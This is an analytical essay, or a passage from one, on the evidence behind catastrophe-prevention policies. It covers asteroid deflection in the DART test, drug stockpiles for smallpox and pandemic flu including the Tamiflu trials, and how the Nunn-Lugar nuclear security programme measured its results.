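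Before the crash, Dimorphos took 11 hours and 55 minutes to complete an orbit. NASA had set a change of 73 seconds as the minimum for success, and telescopes on the ground showed that the orbit had shortened by about 33 minutes. Debris thrown backwards by the crash acted like rocket exhaust and added to the push. Researchers estimate that the total push was about 3.6 times what the spacecraft alone would have given, or anywhere from 2.2 to 4.9 times depending on how dense Dimorphos is. The test needed no control group because nothing else could have shortened the orbit by half an hour overnight.

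DART is therefore strong evidence that a spacecraft can hit a small asteroid and move it, but it tested only that part of stopping an impact and is much weaker evidence about the other steps. NASA chose a target whose orbit astronomers had known for years, and took about five years from the start of detailed design to the crash. In a real emergency, governments would have to agree that a threat was serious enough to act on, then build and launch a spacecraft in time. The asteroid might also respond differently to the impact if it were solid metal or a looser pile of rubble.

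Whether a deflection succeeds depends heavily on the amount of warning. The DART spacecraft's crash changed the speed of Dimorphos by about 2.7 millimetres a second. The same change in the speed of a lone asteroid would typically shift its position by about 250 kilometres a year, so moving it by the radius of the Earth would take around 25 years. A heavier spacecraft, or several of them, could shorten that time.

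Size is a bigger problem. An asteroid 1 kilometre across has about 300 times the mass of Dimorphos, so a crash like DART's would change its speed by only about a hundredth of a millimetre a second. In the 2017 estimate, 95% of the remaining risk comes from the global effects of large impacts, and most of the other 5% comes from asteroids the size of Dimorphos. To deflect a large asteroid with little warning, engineers would probably use a nuclear explosion, which nobody has tried on an asteroid.

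## Pandemic stockpiles: animal studies and indirect trials as evidence

A government that wants drugs for the next pandemic has to buy many of them before the pandemic starts, because factories need months to supply a whole country. At that point it doesn't know which germ will cause the outbreak or how deadly it will be. NASA could test a deflection on a harmless asteroid, but doctors can't give smallpox to volunteers, and nobody can enrol patients in a trial for a flu virus that doesn't exist yet. Officials have relied on animal experiments for smallpox and anthrax, and for pandemic flu they have relied mainly on trials in people with ordinary flu.

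### The Animal Rule

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires evidence from patients before a company may sell a drug. In 2002 it made an exception, the Animal Rule, for products against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. According to the FDA's *Animal Rule Information*, the rule applies only if the condition is serious or life-threatening, exposing volunteers to the hazard would be unethical, field studies after an accident or attack have not been feasible, and the company has no other route to approval.

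The FDA then accepts animal studies as evidence of efficacy if they meet four conditions:

- scientists understand reasonably well how the substance causes harm and how the product prevents it
- the product works in more than one species likely to respond as humans do, or in a single species that researchers understand well enough to predict the human response
- the studies measure something clearly related to the benefit people need, usually survival
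- data on how the drug behaves in animals and humans allow researchers to choose an effective human dose

Researchers still have to test the drug's safety in people, but they can use healthy volunteers. These volunteers also help connect the animal results to patients. If animals survive with a certain level of the drug in their blood, researchers can look for a dose that produces at least that level in volunteers without harming them, and infer that the same dose would help a sick person.

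After approval, the company must study the drug in patients if an outbreak makes that feasible and ethical. The label must state that the evidence of efficacy came from animals alone. The FDA lists 19 approvals under the rule, from a pill to protect against a nerve agent in 2003 to a newer version of the same drug in 2024.

### Tecovirimat, from monkeys to people

One of those products is tecovirimat (TPOXX), a smallpox drug the FDA approved in July 2018. Smallpox killed about 30% of the people who caught it, but the last natural case was in 1977, so there were no patients to test the drug on. Researchers instead infected monkeys with monkeypox virus and rabbits with rabbitpox virus, both close relatives of the smallpox virus. Nearly all the untreated animals died, while roughly nine in ten of those treated starting four days after infection survived. In a separate trial, 359 healthy volunteers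 took the human dose. They tolerated it well and had more of the drug in their blood than the treated animals.

Four years later, monkeypox virus spread around the world. Researchers could now test the drug on people with mpox, the disease caused by the same virus that had killed the monkeys. *Tecovirimat for the treatment of mpox* (Zucker, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the STOMP trial in adults with clade II mpox, the milder of the two main types. After 29 days, 83% of patients on tecovirimat had recovered, compared with 84% on placebo, according to CIDRAP's *Tpoxx doesn’t improve on placebo in achieving key mpox outcomes*. The drug didn't reduce pain or clear the virus faster either. The researchers had stopped enrolling patients in December 2024 because an interim analysis already showed no benefit, according to ACTG (2026), the network that ran the trial.

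A trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, against the more dangerous clade I, also found that the drug did not heal patients' lesions faster. CIDRAP's *Mpox drug Tpoxx didn't speed lesion healing in clade 1 patients* reports that patients had less of the drug in their blood than trials in healthy volunteers had led researchers to expect, and that in 35% of them it fell below the minimum effective level between doses. The inference from healthy volunteers to sick people, which the Animal Rule relies on, had therefore partly failed. Low drug levels don't fully explain the result, though, because patients with higher levels did not heal any faster.

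The mpox trials don't prove that tecovirimat would fail against smallpox. In the monkey studies, researchers injected the animals with a lethal dose of virus, treated them early, and counted how many survived. The mpox trials instead measured how fast patients recovered, and most would have recovered without the drug. Fewer than 2% of the patients in the Congo trial died, too few to show whether the drug prevents deaths. Still, these trials are the closest human test of the drug that anyone has been able to run, and neither found a benefit, so the case for stockpiling it is weaker than it was in 2018.

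### Tamiflu and ordinary flu

Flu pandemics are much better documented than smallpox attacks because there have been four since 1918. Researchers can also enrol plenty of flu patients in trials. Even so, governments bought Tamiflu (oseltamivir) largely for benefits that the trials had not measured.

In February 2005, when people were catching bird flu from poultry, Britain's health department decided to stockpile Tamiflu. Over the next eight years, the department bought nearly 40 million units for £424 million, according to the National Audit Office's *Access to clinical trial information and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013). It spent another £136 million on Relenza, a similar drug, in case the virus became resistant to Tamiflu. The *BMJ* and Cochrane, a non-profit that reviews medical evidence, reported in 2014 that the United States had spent more than $1.3 billion on its own antiviral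 reserve.

Roche, the manufacturer, had tested Tamiflu on people with ordinary seasonal flu and measured mainly how long their symptoms lasted. To conclude that the drug would save lives in a pandemic, officials had to assume that it would work as well against a new virus. They also had to assume that a drug that shortens an illness also prevents people from dying of it. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, compared what different bodies had accepted:

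| Assessor | Shorter illness | Fewer complications | Fewer hospital admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US FDA | 1 to 1.5 days | Not accepted | Not mentioned |
| European Medicines Agency | 1 to 1.5 days | Some evidence | Not mentioned |
| NICE, which advises the British health service | 0.5 to 1.5 days | Limited evidence | No clear evidence |
| World Health Organization, 2004 | 1 to 2 days sooner back to normal activities | Yes | Yes, on a preliminary analysis |
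| British health department, 2007 | 0.5 to 1.5 days | Yes | Yes |
| British health department, 2011 | About 1 day | Some evidence | No significant evidence |
| Cochrane, 2012 | 21 hours | Could not assess | No reduction |

All of them agreed that the drug shortens the illness. But only two found evidence that it reduces hospital admissions: the World Health Organization, whose guidance recommended antivirals for a pandemic, and the department that was buying them. By 2011 the department no longer found significant evidence of this reduction.

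The trials were too small to show whether Tamiflu prevented deaths. If ordinary flu killed one in 1,000 of the patients who enrolled, a trial would need about 47,000 people in each arm to show that the drug halved that risk. The 20 Tamiflu trials that Cochrane later analysed had 9,623 participants in total.

Officials made the first purchase without a business case because they thought it was too urgent to wait for one. In 2008 they wrote one for a much bigger stockpile, with enough antivirals for 80% of the population. The Cabinet Office had found no published evidence that antivirals reduced deaths, and very little that they reduced complications or hospital admissions. The government's scientific advisers nevertheless recommended assuming that the drugs would cut admissions and deaths by 40% to 50%. For deaths, they drew on an unpublished analysis of an American insurer's claims, presented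 at a conference in Malta in 2005. Under these assumptions, the whole package of antivirals, antibiotics and vaccines had a net benefit of £10.5 billion to £32.4 billion a year in the worst case, depending on how often pandemics came.

### The fight for the unpublished trials

In 2006 Cochrane had also judged Tamiflu effective. While updating that work in 2009, its reviewers received a query about one of their main sources. This was a study sponsored by Roche that pooled ten trials and found fewer complications and hospital admissions among patients given Tamiflu. Eight of the ten trials were unpublished, so outsiders could not check them. Cochrane withdrew the updated review and asked Roche for the data.

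The dispute lasted more than three years, much of it in public, and the *BMJ* campaigned for the data's release. Cochrane stopped relying on journal articles about Tamiflu because they sometimes conflicted with Roche's internal reports of the same trials. In April 2013 Roche agreed to hand over its reports on all the Tamiflu trials it had sponsored.

Using these reports, Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014) found in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by 16.8 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It raised the share of patients who vomited by about 4.6 percentage points and the share with nausea by 3.7. Taking it as a precaution reduced the risk of developing flu symptoms by 3 percentage points for individuals and 13.6 for members of a household. Tamiflu reduced pneumonia by one percentage point when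 doctors recorded what patients reported, but had no significant effect in the trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form.

The reviewers found no significant effect on hospital admissions. Their best estimate was a reduction of 0.15 percentage points, with a range from an increase of 0.78 to a reduction of 0.91. Only about 2% of the untreated patients went to hospital, so a reduction of 0.91 points would cut admissions by almost half. The trials therefore did not support the assumption of a 40% to 50% cut, but they could not quite rule it out.

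Other researchers objected that Cochrane had counted everyone who took the drug, including many who turned out not to have flu. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* describes a later analysis, supported by a grant from Roche, which found that the drug helped only patients with laboratory-confirmed infection. The objection is reasonable if the question is whether the drug acts on the virus, but it matters less to a government that would hand out pills during a pandemic, often without a test. Hanula, Bortolussi-Courval and colleagues (2023) have since looked only at confirmed cases, in *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*. Across 15 trials with 6,166 patients, they found no reduction in first admissions to hospital.

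### Deaths among hospital patients

The best evidence that Tamiflu saves lives comes from observational studies, which compare patients whose doctors chose to give the drug with patients whose doctors did not. *ECDC expert opinion on efficacy and effectiveness of neuraminidase inhibitors* reports that, in pooled records of people who went to hospital during the 2009 pandemic, those who received Tamiflu or a similar drug had 19% lower odds of dying. *Oseltamivir Treatment vs Supportive Care for Seasonal Influenza Requiring Hospitalization*, a Canadian study of 11,073 patients, also linked Tamiflu to fewer deaths.

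Comparisons like these can mislead because patients have to survive long enough to be treated. A patient who dies on the first day, before a doctor prescribes anything, counts as untreated, while one who gets the drug on the third day has already survived for two days. The treated group will then have a lower death rate even if the drug does nothing. Wolkewitz and Schumacher (2016), in *Neuraminidase Inhibitors and Hospital Mortality in British Patients with H1N1 Influenza A*, corrected for this in the records of 1,391 British patients. They found no direct effect on the death rate, although treated patients left hospital about three days sooner.

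In 2026 a randomized trial tested Tamiflu on critically ill patients. Burrell, Webb and Cheng write in *REMAP-CAP Oseltamivir Results Explainer* that doctors had extended the results for mild flu to intensive care because it "seemed reasonable". Their trial, REMAP-CAP, randomly assigned 442 patients to five days of Tamiflu, ten days of it, or no antiviral. About 20% of the patients on Tamiflu died within 90 days, compared with 14% of those without it. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early, after the results met their preset threshold for concluding that the drug was worse than no treatment.

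It is too soon to say that Tamiflu kills these patients. The SGEM (2026), a podcast that appraises medical studies, accepts that the drug should not be routine in intensive care, but points out that the patients on Tamiflu started out sicker. Only 79 of the 139 hospitals and other sites were willing to leave patients untreated, and when the investigators adjusted for severity using only the flu patients' data, the range of plausible effects included the possibility that the drug does no harm. RECOVERY, a large British trial, is still enrolling critically ill patients, and its *Information for site staff in the UK* (2026) calls a major harm possible but "very surprising".

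The trial is much stronger evidence against a large benefit, because a drug that halved deaths in this group would be very unlikely to produce such a result. But these patients had typically been ill for five days, and Tamiflu is supposed to work best if started within two days. Nobody has yet run a trial large enough to show whether early treatment prevents deaths, which is what the stockpiles were mainly for.

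### Whether the stockpile was worth buying

Britain's auditors concluded in 2013 that a stockpile was probably justified even on more cautious estimates of the drug's benefits, but they were less convinced about its size. The department's own figures showed that stocking antivirals for half the population would do little more good than stocking them for a quarter, if the people most at risk were treated first. The department replied that treating them first might be impossible in practice, and that the public would expect everyone who fell ill to get treatment.

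Members of Parliament were more critical. The Public Accounts Committee's *Lack of consensus over how well Tamiflu actually works* (2014) described the case for the current stockpile as based on "judgement rather than on evidence" of effectiveness in a pandemic. The committee asked the department to reconsider how much it needed before spending another £49 million on replacements.

A later model shows how the auditors could be right despite the poor evidence. In *Evidence synthesis and decision modelling to support complex decisions*, Watson, Chen and colleagues (2017) estimated the value of a £560 million stockpile by multiplying the chance of a pandemic within ten years by the share of people infected, the share of infected people who die, and the share of those deaths that the drug prevents. For the last number, they used the observational studies of hospital patients and asked five independent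 reviewers how much bias had probably inflated the results. The reviewers' answers lowered the estimated reduction in deaths from 17% to 11%.

On average, the stockpile was still worth £444 million more than it cost, although there was a 77% chance that it would lose money. Most of its value came from rare, severe pandemics. Because the benefit rises in proportion to the share of deaths prevented, the stockpile would break even if the drug prevented only about 6% of deaths among hospital patients. Officials could therefore have made a more honest case with a much smaller number than the assumed 40% to 50%. But the model doesn't justify the stockpile if the drug prevents no deaths among those patients, which the 2026 trial makes more plausible.

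Even an effective drug could leave hospitals overwhelmed in a severe pandemic. Gavish and Huppert (2026), in *Transforming pandemic influenza antiviral stockpiling using a capacity-based approach*, assumed that every sick person would get antivirals and that the drugs would cut hospital admissions by 30% to 60%. In a pandemic like those of 1957 and 1968, this would keep demand for hospital beds manageable in Britain, Japan and the United States. In one like that of 1918, demand would still be five to nine times the available capacity. Preventing some of those admissions would be worthwhile, but a government could not count on the stockpile to keep its hospitals working in the severe pandemics that account for most of the stockpile's estimated value.

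### The US Strategic National Stockpile

The United States keeps drugs, vaccines and medical supplies worth billions of dollars in its Strategic National Stockpile. To decide what goes into it, the Department of Homeland Security identifies the agents that pose a serious threat to the population, and the health department works out which products would be needed and how much of each. The Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise, an interagency group, advises on priorities. The U.S. Code's *Strategic National Stockpile and security countermeasure procurements* requires a threat-based review that covers the quantities bought and whether manufacturers could make more.

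The law requires less evidence for the government to buy a product than for a company to sell it. The government may buy a drug that the FDA has not approved if the data support a reasonable conclusion that the drug will qualify for approval within ten years. It ordered about two million courses of tecovirimat in 2011, seven years before the FDA approved the drug.

Between fiscal years 2015 and 2021, the health department committed nearly $5 billion to the stockpile, excluding Covid money, and GAO found that most of it went to products for anthrax and smallpox. The stockpile held most of the types of product that annual reviews recommended, but often in smaller quantities than recommended, which officials blamed on their budget. HSToday reported that the department reorganised the expert group and did not complete the reviews for 2020 to 2022, so it relied on older reviews when buying for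 the stockpile during the Covid pandemic.

Covid-19 exposed the shortages. In March 2020 the health department said it held about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks the country might need in a year of severe pandemic. It had handed out many of its best masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them. Voters seldom reward a government for supplies that sit unused. The government had a defensible reason to prioritize anthrax and smallpox, since hospitals buy masks anyway but hardly anyone except a government buys anthrax vaccine. But that reasoning fails when every country wants masks at once. Congress later paid for large purchases of Covid supplies, and GAO found that the stockpile then held far more of them than before the pandemic.

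Drugs expire, so a stockpile is a permanent expense. The American government tests some old drugs and extends their expiry dates if they are still good. In Britain, patients used 2.4 million units of Tamiflu between 2009 and 2013, while the health department wrote off 10 million. It wrote off 6.5 million of those, worth £74 million, before they expired, because the health service could not show that it had stored them at the right temperature. Auditors can find this kind of waste without a trial, but they can't tell from it whether the stockpile was a mistake, because most stock will expire unused even in a well-run programme.

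### The cancelled mRNA contracts

Governments also pay for the ability to make new vaccines quickly. mRNA vaccines carry genetic instructions for making part of a virus, so a manufacturer can redesign one within days of learning the virus's genetic sequence. In 2020 Moderna gave the first volunteer its Covid vaccine about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the sequence. Manufacturers still grow most flu vaccines in eggs and take around six months to produce them in quantity.

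In May 2025 the US health department cancelled contracts worth up to $766 million for Moderna's bird flu vaccine, calling mRNA technology "under-tested". In August it announced it would end 22 more mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said the data showed these vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu".

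That claim is hard to reconcile with the trials. In Pfizer's Covid trial of about 44,000 people, 162 in the placebo group fell ill with Covid, compared with eight in the vaccinated group. Moderna's trial of about 30,000 people gave a similar result. In June 2025 Moderna reported that, in a trial of about 40,000 people aged 50 and over, those who received its seasonal flu vaccine had 27% fewer cases of flu than those who received a standard vaccine. Kennedy had a better point about infection, since protection against catching Covid faded within months and new variants weakened it further. But protection against severe illness lasted longer, and ordinary flu vaccines don't reliably prevent infection either.

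To support its decision, the department cited a long bibliography of papers on the harms of Covid vaccines, compiled by critics of the vaccines outside government. The physician Jake Scott objected in the medical news outlet STAT that many of the papers were about damage from the virus itself, which would be a reason to vaccinate. The vaccines do cause some harm, such as rare heart inflammation, mostly in young men, and a government could reasonably decide that companies should pay for more of the work. But neither point is evidence that the vaccines don't work.

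The evidence for the bird flu vaccine was indirect. Moderna had given it to about 300 healthy adults, and 98% of them developed antibodies at a level that researchers associate with protection. Antibodies are a proxy for protection, which a trial can't yet measure directly because too few people catch bird flu. The department could fairly have asked how well antibodies predict protection against a new virus, but the same question applies to any vaccine for a flu pandemic that hasn't begun, including the whole-virus vaccines to which the department had committed $500 million that same month.

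## Nunn-Lugar nuclear security: counting warheads when the goal is no attack

The United States has mostly judged its efforts to prevent nuclear theft by counting the weapons it helped to destroy, because it has no sign of protection comparable to the antibodies vaccine researchers can measure in a volunteer's blood. Its main programme, Cooperative Threat Reduction, began in 1991 to help the former Soviet states guard and dismantle their weapons. It is better known as Nunn-Lugar, after its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar.

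### The danger in 1991

In 1990 the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, more than all other countries combined. Hard-line Communists attempted a coup in August 1991, and by the end of the year the country had dissolved. About 4,000 of its nuclear weapons were then in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Improving Metrics for the Department of Defense Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2012). Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, had already asked the United States for help dismantling part of the arsenal.

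The Senate passed the Nunn-Lugar bill by 86 votes to 8, and President George H. W. Bush signed it less than four months after the coup. Congress let the Pentagon move $400 million from its operations and maintenance budget to the programme. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that later wanted Congress to stop funding the programme, wrote that even the firmest opponents of foreign aid had seen the value of this emergency effort.

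Congress had good evidence that the weapons existed and that the state guarding them was collapsing, but none that American money would make them safer, because nobody had ever tried to secure the arsenal of a collapsing superpower. It relied on a chain of reasoning instead. Weapons in a bankrupt country are easier to steal or sell, and a new government might decide to keep the ones on its territory. Destroying a weapon removes both risks, and moving the rest to fewer, better-guarded sites makes theft harder. Scientists with paid civilian work have less reason to sell what they know. If fewer weapons and experts reach hostile governments or terrorists, an attack becomes less likely.

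Each step is plausible, but the size of the benefit depends on how many groups would carry out an attack if they could and whether they could get a weapon elsewhere.

### Known thefts

Soon after the law passed, several cases showed that thieves could get at nuclear material. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a research institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, took home about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a little at a time. Police caught him by accident while arresting acquaintances of his over another theft. In 1993 a naval officer went through a hole in the fence of a fuel store near Murmansk, broke a padlock and stole about 4.5 kilograms of enriched uranium. In December 1994 Czech police seized 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in Prague. None of these amounts reached the 25 kilograms usually considered enough for a bomb, and nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of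 a complete warhead.

These cases are good evidence of the hazard, but we can't use them to estimate how often thefts happened, because the police mostly catch thieves who try to sell. Since the late 1990s, governments have reported much smaller seizures of highly enriched uranium, usually well under a kilogram. Better locks and guards could explain the change, but Russia's economic recovery may also have made its nuclear workers less desperate, or smugglers may have become harder to catch.

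The National Academy of Sciences describes the same ambiguity at borders, where a rise in seizures can mean that smuggling has increased or that guards are catching more of it. Seizures of material for weapons of mass destruction are rare, and experts were "cautiously optimistic" that this was because such smuggling is rare.

### The scorecard

For years the programme's main evidence of success was a list of weapons destroyed and sites secured. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2022) reproduces the final version, from May 2013. These are its main entries:

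| Entry | Number around 1994 | Done by May 2013 | Target for 2018 | Type of measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 | Output: weapons removed |
| Intercontinental missiles destroyed | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 | Output: weapons removed |
| Missile silos eliminated | 831 | 498 | 652 | Output: weapons removed |
| Mobile launchers destroyed | 442 | 197 | 359 | Output: weapons removed |
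| Bombers eliminated | 233 | 155 | 155 | Output: weapons removed |
| Submarine-launched missiles eliminated | 936 | 695 | 748 | Output: weapons removed |
| Missile submarines destroyed | 48 | 33 | 40 | Output: weapons removed |
| Train shipments of warheads | – | 616 | 829 | Output: protection added |
| Warhead storage sites upgraded | – | 24 | 24 | Output: protection added |
| Biological laboratories secured | – | 47 | 82 | Output: protection added |

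Every entry is an output, and none measures whether a theft or an attack was prevented. The destroyed missiles come closest to an outcome, since nobody can steal or launch them. A warhead counts as deactivated once it is off its missile, even if nobody has taken it apart.

The scorecard also gives progress as a percentage of the programme's own targets, which can mislead. Bombers are at 100%, though 78 of the 233 were never targeted for elimination. The National Academy of Sciences made a similar criticism of the Pentagon's newer metrics, which covered only projects the Pentagon had funded, so Congress couldn't see how much of the threat remained.

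The totals also don't show what Russia would have done without American help. Arms control treaties already required it to destroy many of these missiles and launchers, though it might have done so more slowly or left some of them to rust.

The programme's supporters had a better argument in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. These states had inherited the world's third, fourth and eighth largest nuclear arsenals, and by the end of 1996 all three had sent their warheads to Russia. This was an outcome that outsiders could check. Nunn-Lugar can't be given all the credit, because the three governments also received security assurances and came under heavy diplomatic pressure, and nobody knows what they would have done without the money.

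### The Academy's ranking of measures

By 2009 the programme was increasingly helping partner countries police their borders and detect disease outbreaks. Some national security officials doubted that the Pentagon should be doing the disease work. Congress told the Pentagon to develop measures of the programme's "impact and effectiveness" and to have the National Academy of Sciences review them.

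The National Academy of Sciences committee that reviewed Nunn-Lugar considered treating the program's projects as a trial with control communities, an approach some development researchers use. It rejected the idea because there were too few projects for meaningful control groups, and because budgets, objectives and political conditions kept changing.

Instead, the committee sorted measures in two ways. A direct measure tracks the objective itself, such as the number of missiles dismantled. A proxy measure tracks something related to it, as cholesterol does for the risk of heart disease. A natural scale has a commonly accepted meaning, like weight or a count of silos, while somebody has to design a constructed scale, such as a five-star rating. The committee ranked the combinations in this order:

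1. direct measures on a natural scale
2. direct measures on a constructed scale
3. proxy measures on a natural scale
4. proxy measures on a constructed scale

Directness comes first because measuring the right thing on a constructed scale is more useful than measuring something else precisely. If an objective has no natural, direct measure, the committee advised breaking it into tasks that are easier to measure. It advised using proxies only when both that and a constructed scale had proved impractical.

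The ranking is sensible, but whether a measure is direct depends on which objective we choose. The number of missiles destroyed is a direct measure if the objective is to destroy missiles, but only a proxy if the objective is to prevent a nuclear attack. A programme can therefore get the highest ranking for its measures by choosing a modest objective.

The National Academy of Sciences committee wrote that "metrics cannot measure something that does not happen," and that no particular action can be shown to have led to the absence of attacks. Officials can derive proxies from a model of what creates the risk, such as poorly guarded stores or unpaid scientists. If the model is wrong, the proxies can improve while the danger stays the same.

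### Missiles, borders and laboratories

Counting works well for missiles because American officials knew roughly how many there were from treaty declarations, inspectors could check that a missile was gone, and the job had an end. It works similarly for chemical weapons. At Shchuchye in Russia, the programme helped to build and run a plant that neutralised nerve agent, and the committee thought the quantity destroyed was a good measure of its work. But the Pentagon's measures left out worker safety and pollution, and the depot held only about a seventh of the Russian chemical weapons still awaiting destruction.

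Guarding weapons is harder to measure. The programme taught the instructors who trained staff at Russian warhead stores, but Americans had no access to the stores. They could count the secure railcars they supplied but couldn't see them in use. The committee concluded that these metrics measured only inputs.

An accurate count of secured sites may still be a poor measure of risk. Suppose that ten sites each have a 1% chance of losing material in a given year, and engineers make nine of them theft-proof. The yearly chance of a theft falls from about 10% to 1% if thieves don't adapt, but it may hardly fall at all if they all turn to the tenth site. The programme would report nine upgraded sites in both cases. Insiders like Smirnov can't easily switch to another site, so the first case is probably closer to the truth for thefts like his. Smugglers can switch more easily, which is one reason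 the committee disliked the Pentagon's count of miles of border secured. The count treated every mile alike, but in Ukraine officials and the local border guards had ranked stretches of border by risk and started with the riskiest.

Border services also use ordinary smuggling as a proxy for nuclear smuggling, because they hope never to have enough nuclear cases for statistics. For example, Ukrainian guards had intercepted smuggled frozen chicken legs. The committee thought there was a strong case for counting this as a success, since guards who can detect smuggled chicken may also be able to detect uranium, but complained that the Pentagon hadn't made that case.

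Counting is least useful for measuring progress at foreign laboratories. The aim was for partner countries to store dangerous germs safely, detect outbreaks and report them honestly, which depends on habits and trust as much as on equipment. The Pentagon had 49 metrics for this work and at first gave them all equal weight. One compared a country's biosafety laws with American standards, although a country can have good laws and careless laboratories, or the reverse. Unlike a destroyed missile, a secure laboratory also needs money and trained staff every year to remain secure.

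The committee suggested weighting each metric by its importance and by the gap between what a country could do and what it needed to do. In its illustration, securing dangerous germs scored 100 where the gap was large, and minor written procedures scored 1. These weights are still judgements, but others can dispute them. The committee also recommended building exercises into projects where appropriate. An exercise in which a laboratory has to identify and report a dangerous germ is a component test, and is much better evidence than the number of people who attended a course.

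### A survey of 602 scientists

The nearest thing to evidence that Nunn-Lugar and related programmes worked concerns scientists. Western governments feared that unpaid weapons experts would sell their knowledge. In 1994 the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), founded by the United States, Russia, Japan and the European Union, began funding civilian research by teams that included such experts.

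Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists between November 2002 and January 2003. Their paper, *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), reported that one in five would consider working in a "rogue" state. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's account of a lecture by Ball, reported that 25% of scientists who had never received a Western grant were willing to work in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea, compared with 12% of those who had received one. Ball concluded that "the programs work".

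About half of the scientists had received Western grants, so each group had roughly 300 people. In a simple random sample of that size, a gap of 13 percentage points would have a margin of error of about six points either way, so luck is unlikely to explain it. Selection is a more serious worry, because scientists had to apply for the grants and win a competition. Those who did may already have had better careers, more Western contacts or warmer feelings towards the West, any of which could make a job in North Korea less attractive even without a grant.

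In the survey, scientists with Western grants were also less likely to "go rogue" than those with only Russian grants. This is some evidence that the grants made a difference, because if Western grants had simply gone to the most successful scientists, Russian grants should have too. But Western grants might also select for Western contacts, which Russian grants don't, and this comparison can't rule out that explanation. A better comparison would be between scientists who received Western grants and the 12% of the sample who had applied and been refused, since both groups wanted the money. The published figure combines the refused applicants with the much larger group who had never applied.

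Gerber and Ball (2008), in *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, describe how they chose the sample, and some of the details matter a good deal:

- They surveyed only institutes that had received ISTC money and had never been closed for weapons work. Russia's nuclear ministry refused them access to its own institutes, where most of the bomb designers were.
- The US State Department paid for the survey, and interviewers told scientists that its purpose was to evaluate Western aid. Gerber and Ball say that officials never pressed them for a particular result, but scientists who hoped for another grant had a reason to give reassuring answers.
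- Only 52 of the scientists they contacted refused to take part. But they had to replace another 130 who were working abroad or somewhere distant, so a survey about willingness to leave missed some of the people who had left.

The survey also measured what scientists said they would consider doing. The National Academies pointed out that just one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, could do great harm. If 1,000 scientists have dangerous knowledge, cutting the willing share from 25% to 12% still leaves 120 of them. Scientists could also share what they know without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) report that Russia closed a training programme for Iranian students in St Petersburg in 1998 on national security grounds.

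Records of where scientists went would be better evidence, but they barely exist. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, about 300 former employees of Biopreparat, the Soviet germ warfare agency, had emigrated, and nobody knew how many had gone to countries of concern. One former director of a bioweapons institute wrote in his memoirs that he had offered his services to the Chinese embassy in 1992.

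A stronger study looked at a private programme. In 1993 the financier George Soros offered $500, about a year's salary, to Soviet scientists who had published at least three papers in leading journals since 1988. Because the cut-off was arbitrary, scientists just below it make a fair comparison group for those just above it. Ganguli (2017), in *Saving Soviet Science*, compared the two groups and found that the grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the cut-off and kept more of them in science. The results for emigration were mixed. In an earlier version of the study, Ganguli (2011) found that the individual grants seemed to reduce it only in Moscow, and that a second grant, for research teams, seemed to make it easier. The study is good evidence that small sums can keep scientists in science during a crisis, but it didn't measure whether the grants kept anyone from working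 for a hostile state.

### Did the aid pay for other weapons?

The Cato Institute argued in the mid-1990s that Nunn-Lugar might make Americans less safe. It said the programme had paid for work that Russia would otherwise have had to fund, which freed the Russian military's resources for the war in Chechnya and for new weapons. It also complained that the programme had destroyed few nuclear weapons and had spent money on things like housing for former Soviet officers.

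The objection has some force. If Russia had planned to spend $100 million on destroying missiles and the United States paid instead, Russia could spend that money on something else. The Pentagon mostly paid American contractors rather than giving Russia cash, but this makes little difference, because equipment also frees money if the recipient would have bought it anyway.

But aid frees money only for work that Russia would have paid for itself. If Russia would have left the missiles in their silos, American help destroyed them without freeing any money. So the Cato Institute's objection is strongest where the programme made the least difference to the number of weapons destroyed. In the early 1990s the Russian state could hardly pay its scientists, so it seems unlikely that it would have spent much on destroying missiles quickly. The objection is more convincing for later years, when Russia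 could afford the work, as it showed in 2013 by taking over the cost.

The Cato Institute's two criticisms are also hard to reconcile. It wrote that the programme had achieved so little that it had not had the chance to waste much money, but a programme that had spent little can't have freed much Russian money for the war in Chechnya. The complaint about results is now out of date, since most of the reductions on the scorecard came later. Nobody has shown how much Russia's military budget gained from the aid, which would require knowing what Russia would have spent without it.

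### The end of Russian cooperation

Russia began to withdraw before its relations with the West collapsed. It signalled that it would leave the ISTC, a decision that WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* linked to the declining political influence of Russian scientists. In October 2012 it refused to renew the Nunn-Lugar agreement. A narrower deal in June 2013 continued most of the nuclear security work but ended joint work on dismantling missiles, bombers and chemical weapons. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Russia and the United States suspended cooperation inside Russia, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, though they kept removing highly enriched uranium from other countries.

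The missiles on the scorecard are still destroyed and the 24 storage sites count as upgraded, but Americans can't check whether the alarms work or who is guarding the sites. Russia also seized two Ukrainian laboratories that the programme had improved, and has accused Ukraine of using American help to develop biological weapons.

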